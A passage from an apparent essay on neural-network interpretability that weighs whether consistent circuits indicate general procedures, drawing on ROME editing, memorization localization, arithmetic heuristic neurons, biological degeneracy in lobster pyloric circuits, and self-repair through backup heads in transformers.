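Each stored item is one term in the sum. To replace the value for a key $k_*$ with a new value $v_*$, one adds a single correction:

$$W' = W + (v_* - W k_*)\,k_*^{\top}$$

This gives $W'k_* = v_*$ and leaves the value for every other key unchanged. Real keys are not at right angles to each other, so ROME, the editing method Meng and colleagues built on this idea, adjusts the correction using statistics gathered from Wikipedia text. On a standard question-answering test, ROME made GPT-2 XL produce the new answer 99.8% of the time.

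A memory of this kind generalizes to new wordings of a question, in that it can return the right city as long as the subject yields roughly the same key. But it cannot give the city of a tower that the training text never mentioned. The same matrix can therefore be used for every question about a landmark while each answer in it is memorized separately, which premise 2 rules out.

Real models are probably not that tidy, and an average can hide the variation between facts. An average effect of 8.7 points could mean that every fact gained 8.7, or that one fact in five gained 43.5 and the others nothing. Hase and colleagues examined 652 facts individually and found that many had their strongest effect outside layers 4 to 9, the layers of GPT-J that ROME's successor MEMIT edits. Some had it in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

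When Hase and colleagues tested ROME, its score for producing the new answer was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. At layer 6, edits worked very slightly worse on facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). They then tried other kinds of edit that seemed more likely to depend on a fact's location, such as erasing or strengthening the fact. Knowing the tracing result as well as the layer explained at most 3.2% more of the variation in success than knowing the layer alone.

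This is weaker evidence against localized recall than it first appears. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, an edit should work at many of them. Hase and colleagues similarly conclude that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". They also say that tracing remains a reasonable way to find where a model carries factual information, and that editing is a separate question. The finding does weaken the use of ROME's success as proof of the location.

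The average pattern also appears in newer models. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the tracing experiment on Gemma 2 2B. It edits layers 3 to 10, where the effect of holding the MLP blocks in their noisy state differed most from the effect of holding attention in its noisy state.

Factual recall therefore consistently involves the same type of component (MLP blocks) at the same position in the sentence (the last token of the subject), but the layer that matters varies much more across examples. This contradicts premise 2 if "early to middle MLP layers" counts as one location, but only partially if the layer must be the same for every fact.

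### Mislabelled and copied images

Researchers can also create memorized answers deliberately by training a network on wrong labels. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave random wrong labels to 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. If a network gives one of these images its assigned wrong label, such as "truck" for a frog, it must have memorized that label. They then searched for the parts of a small image classifier, ResNet-9, on which each answer depended. At every step they switched off the one neuron (here, a whole channel of a layer) whose removal most hurt the prediction for the chosen image while doing little harm to predictions for others, until the answer changed.

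Changing the network's answer for a mislabelled image required switching off an average of 5.1 neurons, compared with 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. For over 90% of the mislabelled images, fewer than ten were enough, so the memorized answers were more localized. Switching off the neurons behind a mislabelled image also did less harm to the rest of the training set, with accuracy afterwards about 10% higher than for a correctly labelled image. This suggests that those neurons did little else. Without this second result, the low counts might only mean that the network had learned the wrong labels weakly, so that slight damage changed its answer.

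The neurons were scattered over many layers, and no layer specialized in memorizing. Maini and colleagues reset one layer at a time to its untrained state and retrained it on correctly labelled images only, with the rest of the network frozen. For most layers, the network again gave the mislabelled images their wrong labels, even though those images were not used to retrain the layer. The frozen layers evidently held enough information to produce the wrong labels.

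This localization is within individual examples. Each mislabelled image depends on a few neurons, but these differ from image to image, and a circuit built from the neurons that recur across many images would leave out most of the neurons these images depend on. Premise 2 predicts this, so the finding supports it.

*Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result in Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. For certain prompts, the model reproduces a training image almost regardless of the random noise it starts from. Using 500 such prompts, the researchers looked for neurons with unusually strong activations and switched them off. For many prompts, switching off a single neuron was enough to make the model produce varied images. According to the researchers, such a neuron triggers the copying, and other parts of the network then carry it out.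 Each copied image again has its own neuron or handful of neurons, but these all lie in one type of layer, the "value" layers through which the prompt's content enters the image network. The researchers searched only there because blocking those layers stopped the copying more cleanly than blocking others. Memorized images would therefore appear to have a consistent location in an analysis of whole layers, but not in an analysis of individual neurons.

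In language models, memorized labels are more diffuse. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, trained four twelve-layer models on twelve text classification tasks with 15% of the labels wrong. They then replaced layers with the corresponding ones from a model trained on the right labels, or retrained layers on clean examples. In most cases, changing a single layer undid less than 15% of the memorization. For two tasks in one model, undoing it completely took seven to ten of the twelve layers. Which layers mattered most depended on the task, and deeper layers mattered more where the model generalized better to new data. These results also favour premise 2 as a claim about what usually happens, because the location of memorization varies between tasks.

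Training can make a network memorize in one place, however. Maini and colleagues did this with a method they call example-tied dropout, which keeps some neurons active for every training image and gives each image a small set of extra neurons that are active only for that image. The shared neurons are trained on every image, so they learn what images of a class have in common. An image's extra neurons can store whatever is peculiar to it, including a wrong label. At test time, the researchers switched off all the extra neurons.

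On CIFAR-10, this cut accuracy on the mislabelled training images, measured against their wrong labels, from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, and many of the newly misclassified images were odd or ambiguous ones that the network had probably memorized too. Accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Accuracy on the mislabelled images also fell from 100% to 0.1% for handwritten digits and from 99.6% to 1.4% for photographs of house numbers.

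Treated as a single component, the extra neurons matter for nearly every mislabelled image, and everything they contribute is memorized. They form a consistently localized mechanism with no general procedure. Because this mechanism was built on purpose, it proves that such mechanisms can exist but shows little about how often ordinary training produces them. Each image still has its own neurons within the component, so here too, whether the localization is consistent depends on the size of the unit.

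### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Addition was the exception in Li and Subramani's study. Ablating the components that belonged to the addition circuit and not to another task's circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. So addition seems to have components that are consistent, important and specific. If consistency is ever a sign of a general procedure, it should be one for addition.

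In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) analyzed such a circuit in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used problems that the model answered correctly, such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300. In Llama 3 8B, where any number up to 1,000 is a single token, they located the circuit by activation patching.

The first MLP block adds information to each number, such as whether it is above 100 or ends in 8. For all four operations, the same three attention heads then copy the first number, the operation and the second number to the final position. The MLP blocks from layer 16 onwards produce the answer, which a probe could not read reliably before that point. Addition, subtraction and division needed six heads in all, and multiplication needed twenty. With everything else replaced by its average, the circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 on problems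 not used to find it. One fixed set of components therefore accounts for most of the model's behaviour across problems, so the localization is consistent.

About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) in the later MLP blocks were enough. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each of them was active and which answers it promoted. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to the remainder when an operand or the result is divided by a small number, to a digit in a certain place, or to two equal operands. No such neuron can solve a problem alone, but their contributions add up. Suppose that for 226 − 68, one neuron promotes results from 150 to 180, another promotes results ending in 8, and a third promotes results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 are promoted by both of the first two,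 and of these the third promotes only 158, the right answer.

The researchers call this a bag of heuristics. They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. Matches were easy to get, though, because there were many possible rules (ranges of several lengths and starting points, remainders for eleven different divisors, three-digit patterns) and a neuron counted as a match if 60% of its strongest responses fitted. The ablations are better evidence. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to a given problem lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply.

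The model's mistakes also look like those of a patchwork. Problems it got wrong had, on average, slightly more applicable neurons than problems it got right, but these neurons gave less total support to the correct answer. For example, a neuron for even numbers might activate for most even numbers but not for 226. Column addition has no comparable way to fail on one ordinary number and succeed on its neighbours.

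Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J had the same circuit layout as Llama, with a few heads that copied the numbers and the operation, followed by MLP blocks that produced the answer. Yet the 8-billion-parameter Llama got 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right, while Pythia got 30% and 4%, and GPT-J got 23% and 9%. A researcher who saw only the location of the circuit could not have told which model was accurate. Because Nikankin and colleagues searched for circuits only on problems that each model solved, the comparison does not show what happens inside Pythia and GPT-J on the many problems they get wrong.

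The patchwork's location was stable over training as well as over inputs, and it is not a stage that the models pass through on the way to something better. In copies of Pythia saved from step 23,000 of training to the last step, 143,000, switching off 25 heuristic neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero every time. At each earlier stage, neurons that were still part of the mechanism at the end of training supplied an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution.

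A bag of heuristics may not be the opposite of a general procedure. Nikankin and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues (2024), who found that language models represent numbers partly by periodic features, which are another way of recording remainders. Rules about remainders extend to numbers of any size, since the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers added, but the rules about ranges tie the method to familiar numbers. Many neurons may also carry out a procedure together that researchers miss when they examine neurons one at a time and sort them into categories chosen by people. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that reads numbers digit by digit might learn something closer to column addition.

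Later work has not removed the difficulty for premise 2. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* reports recurring heuristic neurons, and Sun's addition study reports order effects. Both findings fit a model that adds well on some kinds of problem without a method that covers them all. They raise the estimated probability of finding a consistent circuit in a network without a general procedure. There are too few cases to determine that probability, but for circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, a likelihood ratio close to 1 now looks more realistic than a ratio of 3.

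### Whether smaller units save the premise

Premise 2 is more plausible when the units are neurons. In Nikankin and colleagues' account, the model uses the same MLP blocks for 226 − 68 and 47 + 38 but largely different neurons, because different rules apply. Even the neurons that matter most on average differ between operations, with a 54% overlap between the sets for two operations. Mislabelled images and copied images likewise have their own neurons. One might therefore restrict the premise to neurons and take consistent neurons as the sign of a general procedure.

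The neurons a model uses vary from input to input even when the model does very well. All five of Li and Subramani's models scored 100% on indirect object identification, and ablating the neurons that recurred across sentences did not change their accuracy. Li and Subramani also studied Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, which describes the residual stream as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Removing the 256 features that recurred across sentences also left accuracy at 100%, but removing the features that mattered most for each sentence made the correct name at least 160,000 times less probable. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ each time.

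Any method of finding the right name must internally distinguish a sentence whose answer is "Mary" from one whose answer is "John", just as any method of subtraction must distinguish 158 from 85. If separate neurons or features represent those values, the active ones will change with the input, however general the method is. Measured reuse also depends on the choice of units. For addition in Gemma 2 2B, reuse was 4% for neurons and 41% for features on the same problems.

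## Degeneracy and redundancy in nervous systems

Premise 1 states that a network with a general procedure uses the same parts on every input. Biologists have studied for decades whether a function that an animal performs reliably must always depend on the same parts of its nervous system. Although digesting a meal or lifting a cup is not a general procedure in the way column addition is, an animal has to do both under many different conditions. If reliable function required fixed parts, we would expect to find the same parts of the nervous system responsible each time.

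### Different parts with the same function

Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally (2001) defined degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. Redundancy means that identical elements perform the same function. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* (2023), a commentary on degeneracy in neuroscience, starts from the classic example, the genetic code. A cell reads a gene in three-letter groups called codons, and several codons can specify the same amino acid. For instance, GAA and GAG both specify glutamic acid. A cell with two identical copies of a gene has redundancy instead, but this can become degeneracy over time if the copies collect different mutations and still do the same job.

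*Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, which applies the idea to the immune system, compares ways of propelling a boat. Two engines are redundant, and bad fuel can stop both. Sails and oars are degenerate, and a calm stops only the sails. Edelman and Gally included this dependence on conditions in their account of degeneracy, in which elements may do the same thing in one context and different things in another. Even codons can behave this way. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, cite experiments by Subramaniam and colleagues (2013) in which environmental stress made codons for the same amino acid differ in how much protein bacteria produced from them.

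### Measuring degeneracy and redundancy

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999) proposed a measure of each property for a system $X$ of $n$ elements that drives a set of outputs $O$. Both use mutual information, which is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another:

$$MI(A;O) = H(A) + H(O) - H(A,O)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity in bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot by itself show that the elements affect the output. The measures therefore require injecting random noise into some of the elements, leaving the rest alone, and calculating the mutual information between the disturbed elements and the output. The superscript $P$, for "perturbed", marks information obtained in this way.

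Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, restate the formula for redundancy, which in slightly simpler notation is

$$R(X;O) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} MI^P(X_i;O) - MI^P(X;O)$$

The sum is the total information the output gives about each element when only that element is perturbed. The last term is the information the output gives about all the elements when they are perturbed together. If every element has a separate effect, the two are equal and redundancy is zero. If the effects overlap, the sum counts the overlap more than once.

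Kocaoglu and Alexander give the formula for degeneracy as

$$D(X;O) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\left\langle MI^P(X^k_j;O)\right\rangle - \frac{k}{n}\,MI^P(X;O)\right]$$

The angle brackets stand for the average over all groups of $k$ elements. If information grew in proportion to group size, a group of $k$ elements would supply $k/n$ of the total. Degeneracy is the sum, over all group sizes, of the amount by which the average exceeds that share.

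Three controls and a few lamps are enough for an example. In the first arrangement, each control switches its own lamp. In the second, all three controls are ordinary switches for a single lamp, as on a staircase, and flipping any of them turns it on or off. In the third, there are three lamps and each control has two buttons for two different lamps, so that every pair of controls has one lamp in common. Setting a control at random then gives these amounts of information, in bits:

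| Arrangement | One control | Two controls | All three | $R$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lamp each | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One shared lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two lamps each, overlapping | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

In the third arrangement, one control supplies 2 bits where its proportional share would be 1, and two controls supply 3 where their share would be 2. All three together supply exactly their share, so the excesses add up to a $D$ of 2. The staircase switches have a $D$ of 1, even though they are identical and therefore redundant, not degenerate, by Edelman and Gally's definition. The formula does not include how the elements are built. It does give a higher score to the third arrangement, where the controls overlap without being interchangeable.

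The measures also have practical problems. Kocaoglu and Alexander tried the degeneracy measure on random networks of ten on-off elements, loosely modelled on genes that regulate each other. Cutting connections raised the score, apparently because an isolated element with a constant output looks like a very robust one. When they gave every element a small chance of flipping at random, cutting connections lowered the score, as expected. The calculation also becomes infeasible for large networks because it must cover every group of elements. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form more than $10^{43}$ groups.

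Albert and colleagues add that the redundancy formula yields a number without identifying which elements are redundant. Their alternative measure uses only the wiring diagram. It is the share of connections that one can delete while each element still excites and inhibits the same elements as before, directly or indirectly. If 3 of 11 connections can be deleted, redundancy is 3/11. A computer can approximate this measure for networks of thousands of elements. However, a wiring diagram does not show whether two routes perform the same function.

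### Twenty million versions of one rhythm

The pyloric rhythm of lobsters and crabs is the best-known test case for how much a circuit can vary while its output stays the same. A small cluster of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion produces the rhythm, which drives muscles at the exit of the stomach. The neurons fire bursts in a fixed order, starting with the pyloric dilator (PD) neurons, followed by the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron and then the pyloric (PY) neurons. The PD neurons and one other cell form a pacemaker, which sets the tempo by inhibiting the other neurons until the inhibition fades and they fire.

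Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) reduced this circuit to three model neurons, one each for the pacemaker, LP and PY, with seven inhibitory synapses between them. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. The versions had different mixes of ion channels, the pores that let electric charge through a neuron's membrane, but each behaved like a real neuron of its type in isolation. Each synapse could have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens, and the three synapses onto PY could also have a strength of 1. A synapse at 0 does nothing, while one at 100 nearly takes control of the receiving neuron for as long as it is active. The researchers simulated every combination:

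$$\underbrace{5 \times 5 \times 6}_{\text{neurons}} \times \underbrace{5^4 \times 6^3}_{\text{synapses}} = 20{,}250{,}000$$

They first selected the "pyloric-like" circuits, whose neurons burst in the right order, with a pause between the end of the pacemaker's burst and the start of LP's. About 4 million circuits, or 20%, passed. They then compared 15 features of each circuit's rhythm, such as its period, the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, with recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed if every feature was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average, which for the period meant between 0.95 and 2.07 seconds. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

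These circuits had little in common. All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from 0 to 100 nanosiemens. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits and is also weak in real animals.

Two standard deviations is a generous margin, so the circuits might have varied only because their rhythms did. To check, Prinz, Bucher and Marder chose a fast, a medium and a slow circuit and looked for others within 10% of each on every feature. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, respectively. Even within these groups, most synapses varied over the whole range.

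Nearly 98% of the combinations failed, so the circuit does not work with just any values. Circuits with identical synapses could produce completely different rhythms if their neurons differed. The fast, medium and slow groups had different versions of the pacemaker, which suggests that the pacemaker's own tempo largely determines the circuit's. Many individual values can change a great deal, provided that others change to compensate.

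### How much real animals vary

Nowotny and colleagues (2007) objected that a wide range of workable models does not show that animals use the whole range. Development might keep the real values within narrow limits, and a simplified model might tolerate settings that would stop a living circuit from working. Prinz, Bucher and Marder had themselves pointed out one reason their range might be too wide. Real pyloric circuits also have to work when chemicals called neuromodulators change the properties of their neurons and synapses, and some of the successful models might not.

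Later measurements partly support both sides. Marder (2018), in a keynote abstract for the *27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, reports two- to sixfold variation in many important circuit parameters. Stolting and Beer (2026), in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, likewise describe measured ion channel densities as highly variable between individuals. So the variation is real, but a sixfold range is much narrower than the range from 3 to 100 nanosiemens or one that includes 0.

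Which parts of the circuit vary also matters for premise 1, because consistency depends on the size of the unit, as it did for MLP blocks and their neurons. Every lobster has an LP neuron, and silencing it would remove the same phase of the rhythm in all of them, so a researcher who located the mechanism neuron by neuron would find it in the same place each time. The researcher would find differences only at a finer scale, such as a synapse that is strong in one model circuit and absent in another.

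The comparison is also between individuals, so it is closer to retraining a network from a new starting point than to giving one network a new input. There is some evidence of change within an individual. When researchers cut off the signals that the ganglion normally receives from elsewhere, the rhythm stops and then returns over several days. According to Stolting and Beer, the recovered circuits often have different conductances than before. The same animal can thus produce the rhythm in different ways at different times, but premise 1 concerns different inputs to an unchanged network.

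### What single lesions miss

Studies of brain damage come closer to the premise because they examine whether one brain has several systems for the same function. *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions* (2004) distinguishes degeneracy within a brain from degeneracy between people. In the first, one brain has several systems that either work together during a task or include one that stays latent until needed. In the second, each person has only one system, but which one varies from person to person.

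Price and Friston (2002) explained why these arrangements are hard to detect. Researchers who study lesions usually infer that a region is necessary for a function if damage to the region abolishes the function. Suppose that systems A and B can each support the repetition of spoken words. A patient who loses only one can still repeat words using the other, so neither is necessary. Someone who studied only patients with a single lesion might conclude that neither system is involved in repeating words.

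Combined lesions can correct the mistake. In an invented example, healthy people repeat 95% of words correctly, patients without system A repeat 93%, and patients without system B repeat 91%. The separate losses add up to 6 points. If patients without either system repeat only 20%, the combined loss is 75 points. An effect that exceeds the sum of the separate effects is called superadditive. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are analogous, since they matter mainly once the name movers are gone.

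Damaging two parts together can impair a function more than the sum of the impairments from damaging each alone. This superadditive effect can occur whether the parts are degenerate (different structures that can do the same job) or redundant (copies of the same structure). It can also occur in a single system with spare capacity, which might withstand losing a quarter of its neurons but fail after losing half. To identify degeneracy, a researcher has to find a structural difference between the parts or a condition in which they behave differently.

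Degenerate systems can violate premise 1 in two ways. If A and B are both active on every word, ablating them one at a time may reveal no important part. If A handles some words and B others, the important part changes from word to word. The 2004 paper notes that degenerate systems may use similar mechanisms or may implement different cognitive strategies. Premise 1 is about one procedure, so only systems that use similar mechanisms are clear exceptions to it. A person who repeats familiar words from memory and unfamiliar ones sound by sound uses two procedures, so it is not surprising that the two procedures use different parts.

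### Keeping options open

Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, argue that degeneracy is useful and redundancy is wasteful. In their example, being able to lift a cup with either hand is degenerate, and it means a person can still lift the cup if one hand is injured. Using both hands when one would do is redundant.

Their formal definitions differ from those of Tononi, Sporns and Edelman. They come from active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as the updating of beliefs about what causes one's sensations. With $P(s)$ as the belief about a cause $s$ before an observation and $Q(s)$ as the belief after it,

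$$\underbrace{D_{KL}\left[Q(s)\,\Vert\,P(s)\right]}_{\text{redundancy}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q\left[-\ln P(s)\right]}_{\text{cost}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q\left[-\ln Q(s)\right]}_{\text{degeneracy}}$$

Degeneracy is the uncertainty that remains about which cause produced the outcome. Redundancy is how much the belief about the cause had to change. Suppose someone considers both hands equally likely and learns only that the cup went up. Their belief stays at 50:50, so degeneracy is 1 bit and redundancy is 0. If they see that the right hand lifted it, degeneracy falls to 0 and redundancy rises to 1 bit. If they had already been 90% sure it would be the right hand, redundancy would have been only 0.15 bits.

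On this view, a good system keeps several options available and avoids beliefs that need a lot of revision. This conflicts with Sun's preference for a model without duplicate mechanisms, but the two arguments use different measures. Sun penalizes the length of a model's description, which a second mechanism increases even if the model never has to revise a belief. Sajid and colleagues' definitions require a full account of what a system believes before and after each observation, which neuroscientists rarely have. Sajid and colleagues say that neither degeneracy nor redundancy is a property of a particular neuronal system, and that what is redundant in one context may not be in another. A part that is idle during a laboratory task may therefore be important in other contexts.

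### Differences that appear under stress

Marder's laboratory later exposed real pyloric circuits to neuromodulators and to changes in temperature, acidity and potassium. Circuits from all the animals tolerated large changes well. Extreme changes made the rhythm break down, which Marder calls a crash, and the crashes revealed previously invisible differences between animals. Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020), in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, also note that the circuits crash in different ways after extreme temperatures.

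Degeneracy is thus compatible with reliable function across a range of conditions that extends well beyond the ordinary. But two circuits that behave alike within that range may not behave alike outside it.

Onasch and Gjorgjieva studied the problem in a simpler model, a pair of neurons that inhibit each other and so take turns firing. Such circuits underlie rhythmic behaviours like breathing and walking. The researchers generated 750 neurons with random mixes of ion channels and combined them in pairs. From the pairs that alternated almost perfectly, with each neuron starting its burst about halfway through the other's cycle, they selected 7,690 for detailed study. They then strengthened or weakened one type of channel in 15 steps and measured how far the timing shifted from its starting point, averaged over the steps. Circuits with nearly the same rhythm could respond very differently to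 the same change. But certain combinations of conductances predicted how a circuit would respond to a given change, even when the researchers ignored its other conductances.

Heating a ganglion alters the mechanism itself by changing how fast ion channels open and close. In that respect, it is more like adding noise to a network's weights than giving the network an unfamiliar input, such as a twenty-digit sum, which leaves the weights unchanged. Still, the problem for inference is similar to the one posed by a patchwork of heuristics that gets every two-digit sum right.

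Degenerate circuits may also share weaknesses. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) adds a current to the three-neuron pyloric model. The resulting model has 27 intrinsic conductances, which belong to the neurons, and seven synaptic ones. The study used an optimization method to find 100 versions with similar rhythms but widely different conductances. It then changed either the intrinsic or the synaptic conductances by random amounts, up to removing or doubling them, and counted how often the rhythm survived.

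The versions differed in how much change they could tolerate, but all 100 were more sensitive to changes in their intrinsic conductances. One can therefore predict something about how a circuit will fail without knowing its exact values. But all the versions share one wiring diagram and one set of equations, and the journal's editors and reviewers call for tests in other networks before anyone generalizes the result.

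Stolting and Beer also asked which circuits can recover after a disturbance. Neurons adjust their own conductances when they have been too active or too quiet for a long time. This regulation responds to each neuron's average activity, which contains no direct information about the order of firing. If LP and PY swapped places in the cycle, both could be exactly as active as before. Yet real pyloric circuits usually recover the right order as well as the right amount of activity.

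Stolting and Beer generated many model circuits with a pyloric order and searched for regulation rules that would restore each one after a disturbance. They found successful rules for some circuits, but perfect recovery was impossible for others. Recovery worked when, of all the configurations the regulation could reach, only correctly ordered ones had the target average activity, so the average indirectly indicated the order. If incorrectly ordered configurations had the same averages, the regulation could settle on those instead. Stolting and Beer suggest that this may explain why some animals recover from a disturbance better than others. Two circuits with the same rhythm can therefore differ in how well they recover, depending on which other configurations regulation can reach from each.

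## Self-repair in transformers

When researchers ablate a component of a transformer, the contributions of other components often change in ways that preserve some of the model's output. This self-repair is a problem for premise 3, because many discovery methods measure a component's importance by how much worse the output gets without it.

### Backup heads, the Hydra effect and anti-erasure

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while studying indirect object identification. When they ablated the three name movers, the circuit's backup heads began to copy the right name to the output. They also found negative name movers, which lower the score of the name that the name movers promote. They speculated that these heads make the model's answers less confident and so reduce its loss when it is wrong.

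A year later, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model recalling facts. The paper compared two measures of each layer's importance. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top prediction. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers that rely on the missing output.

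This happened partly because a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation. For example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. Late MLP blocks also helped, because they lowered the logit of the top prediction less after the ablation than they did in the intact model. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads were a product of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. This Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

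McGrath and colleagues use two toy circuits to show two different reasons why ablating a component can leave the output unchanged, making the component look unimportant. In both circuits, the output is $y = x + f$, and $x$ normally equals the input $u$. In the erasure circuit, $f = -x$ cancels $x$, so the output is 0 whether or not $x$ is ablated (set to 0). In the self-repair circuit, $f$ is 0 while $x = u$ but becomes $u$ when $x$ is ablated, so $f$ replaces $x$ and the output is still $u$.

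*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the study of self-repair from narrow tasks to ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several models by replacing each head's output with the output it produced on unrelated text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if ablation removes a head's direct contribution of 0.5 to the logit but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found some self-repair for many heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete, but it varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

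Some of it came from normalization. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a number $S$ proportional to the vector's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so $S$ falls to some $S'$ and everything left in the vector counts for more. With $\Delta\text{DE}$ as the change in the ablated head's direct effect, and nothing else responding,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

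Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so normalization makes up 0.19 of the missing 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization compensates for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they treat as rough.

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to a small number of neurons in late MLP blocks, through a mechanism they call anti-erasure. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neurons involved varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single, simple explanation.

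Self-repair also depends on where the ablated component is and what it computes. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of transformers that make predictions from tables of data, found that later layers compensated for the loss of a middle or late layer but not an early one. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in an image model with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the ablated block computed. The amount of compensation depended on what the block computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

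### Removing the name movers and their backups

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage the backup heads prevent in GPT-2 small. In the intact model, the correct name's logit exceeded the other name's by an average of 2.57. They set heads' outputs to zero, one at a time and in groups, and recorded how far this margin fell.

| Heads ablated | Sum of the separate losses | Loss when ablated together |
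|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the three main heads leaves a margin of 2.29, so a researcher who ablated only those heads might conclude that they hardly matter. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Combined brain lesions can reveal the same superadditive pattern.

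The heads' direct contributions changed far more than the margin did. In the intact model, the name movers contributed 2.52 logits to the margin, the backups 0.57 and the other 133 heads −0.77. Without the name movers, the backups contributed 1.68 logits (a gain of 1.11) and the other heads 0.39 (a gain of 1.17), so the backups account for only about half of the repair. The other heads include the negative name movers, so some of their gain may come from those heads lowering the right name's score less than before.

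Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups' response affects the answer by removing the name movers while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact run. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

### Why a dormant backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that a backup head can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant one as long as the main heads are working. Let $q$ be 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are absent. Let $a_b$ be the activation of a backup, normally 1, and let $w$ be a change in the logits that favours the right answer. The model's logits are

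$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[q + (1-q)\,a_b\right]w$$

When the main heads are present, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of $a_b$. Ablating the backup or adjusting it slightly therefore changes nothing, so ablation and gradient-based methods both give it a score of zero. An irrelevant head with the same activation also scores zero, because it doesn't appear in the formula. Once the main heads are ablated, the bracket equals $a_b$, and the right answer depends entirely on the backup.

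Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, therefore ablates each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a set $\mathcal{S}$ of main heads. The score for a head $u$ is

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u\mid\mathcal{S}}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

where $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits from ablating $u$ in the intact model, $\delta z_{u\mid\mathcal{S}}$ is the further change from ablating it after $\mathcal{S}$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change, giving more weight to tokens that the intact model considers probable. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is.

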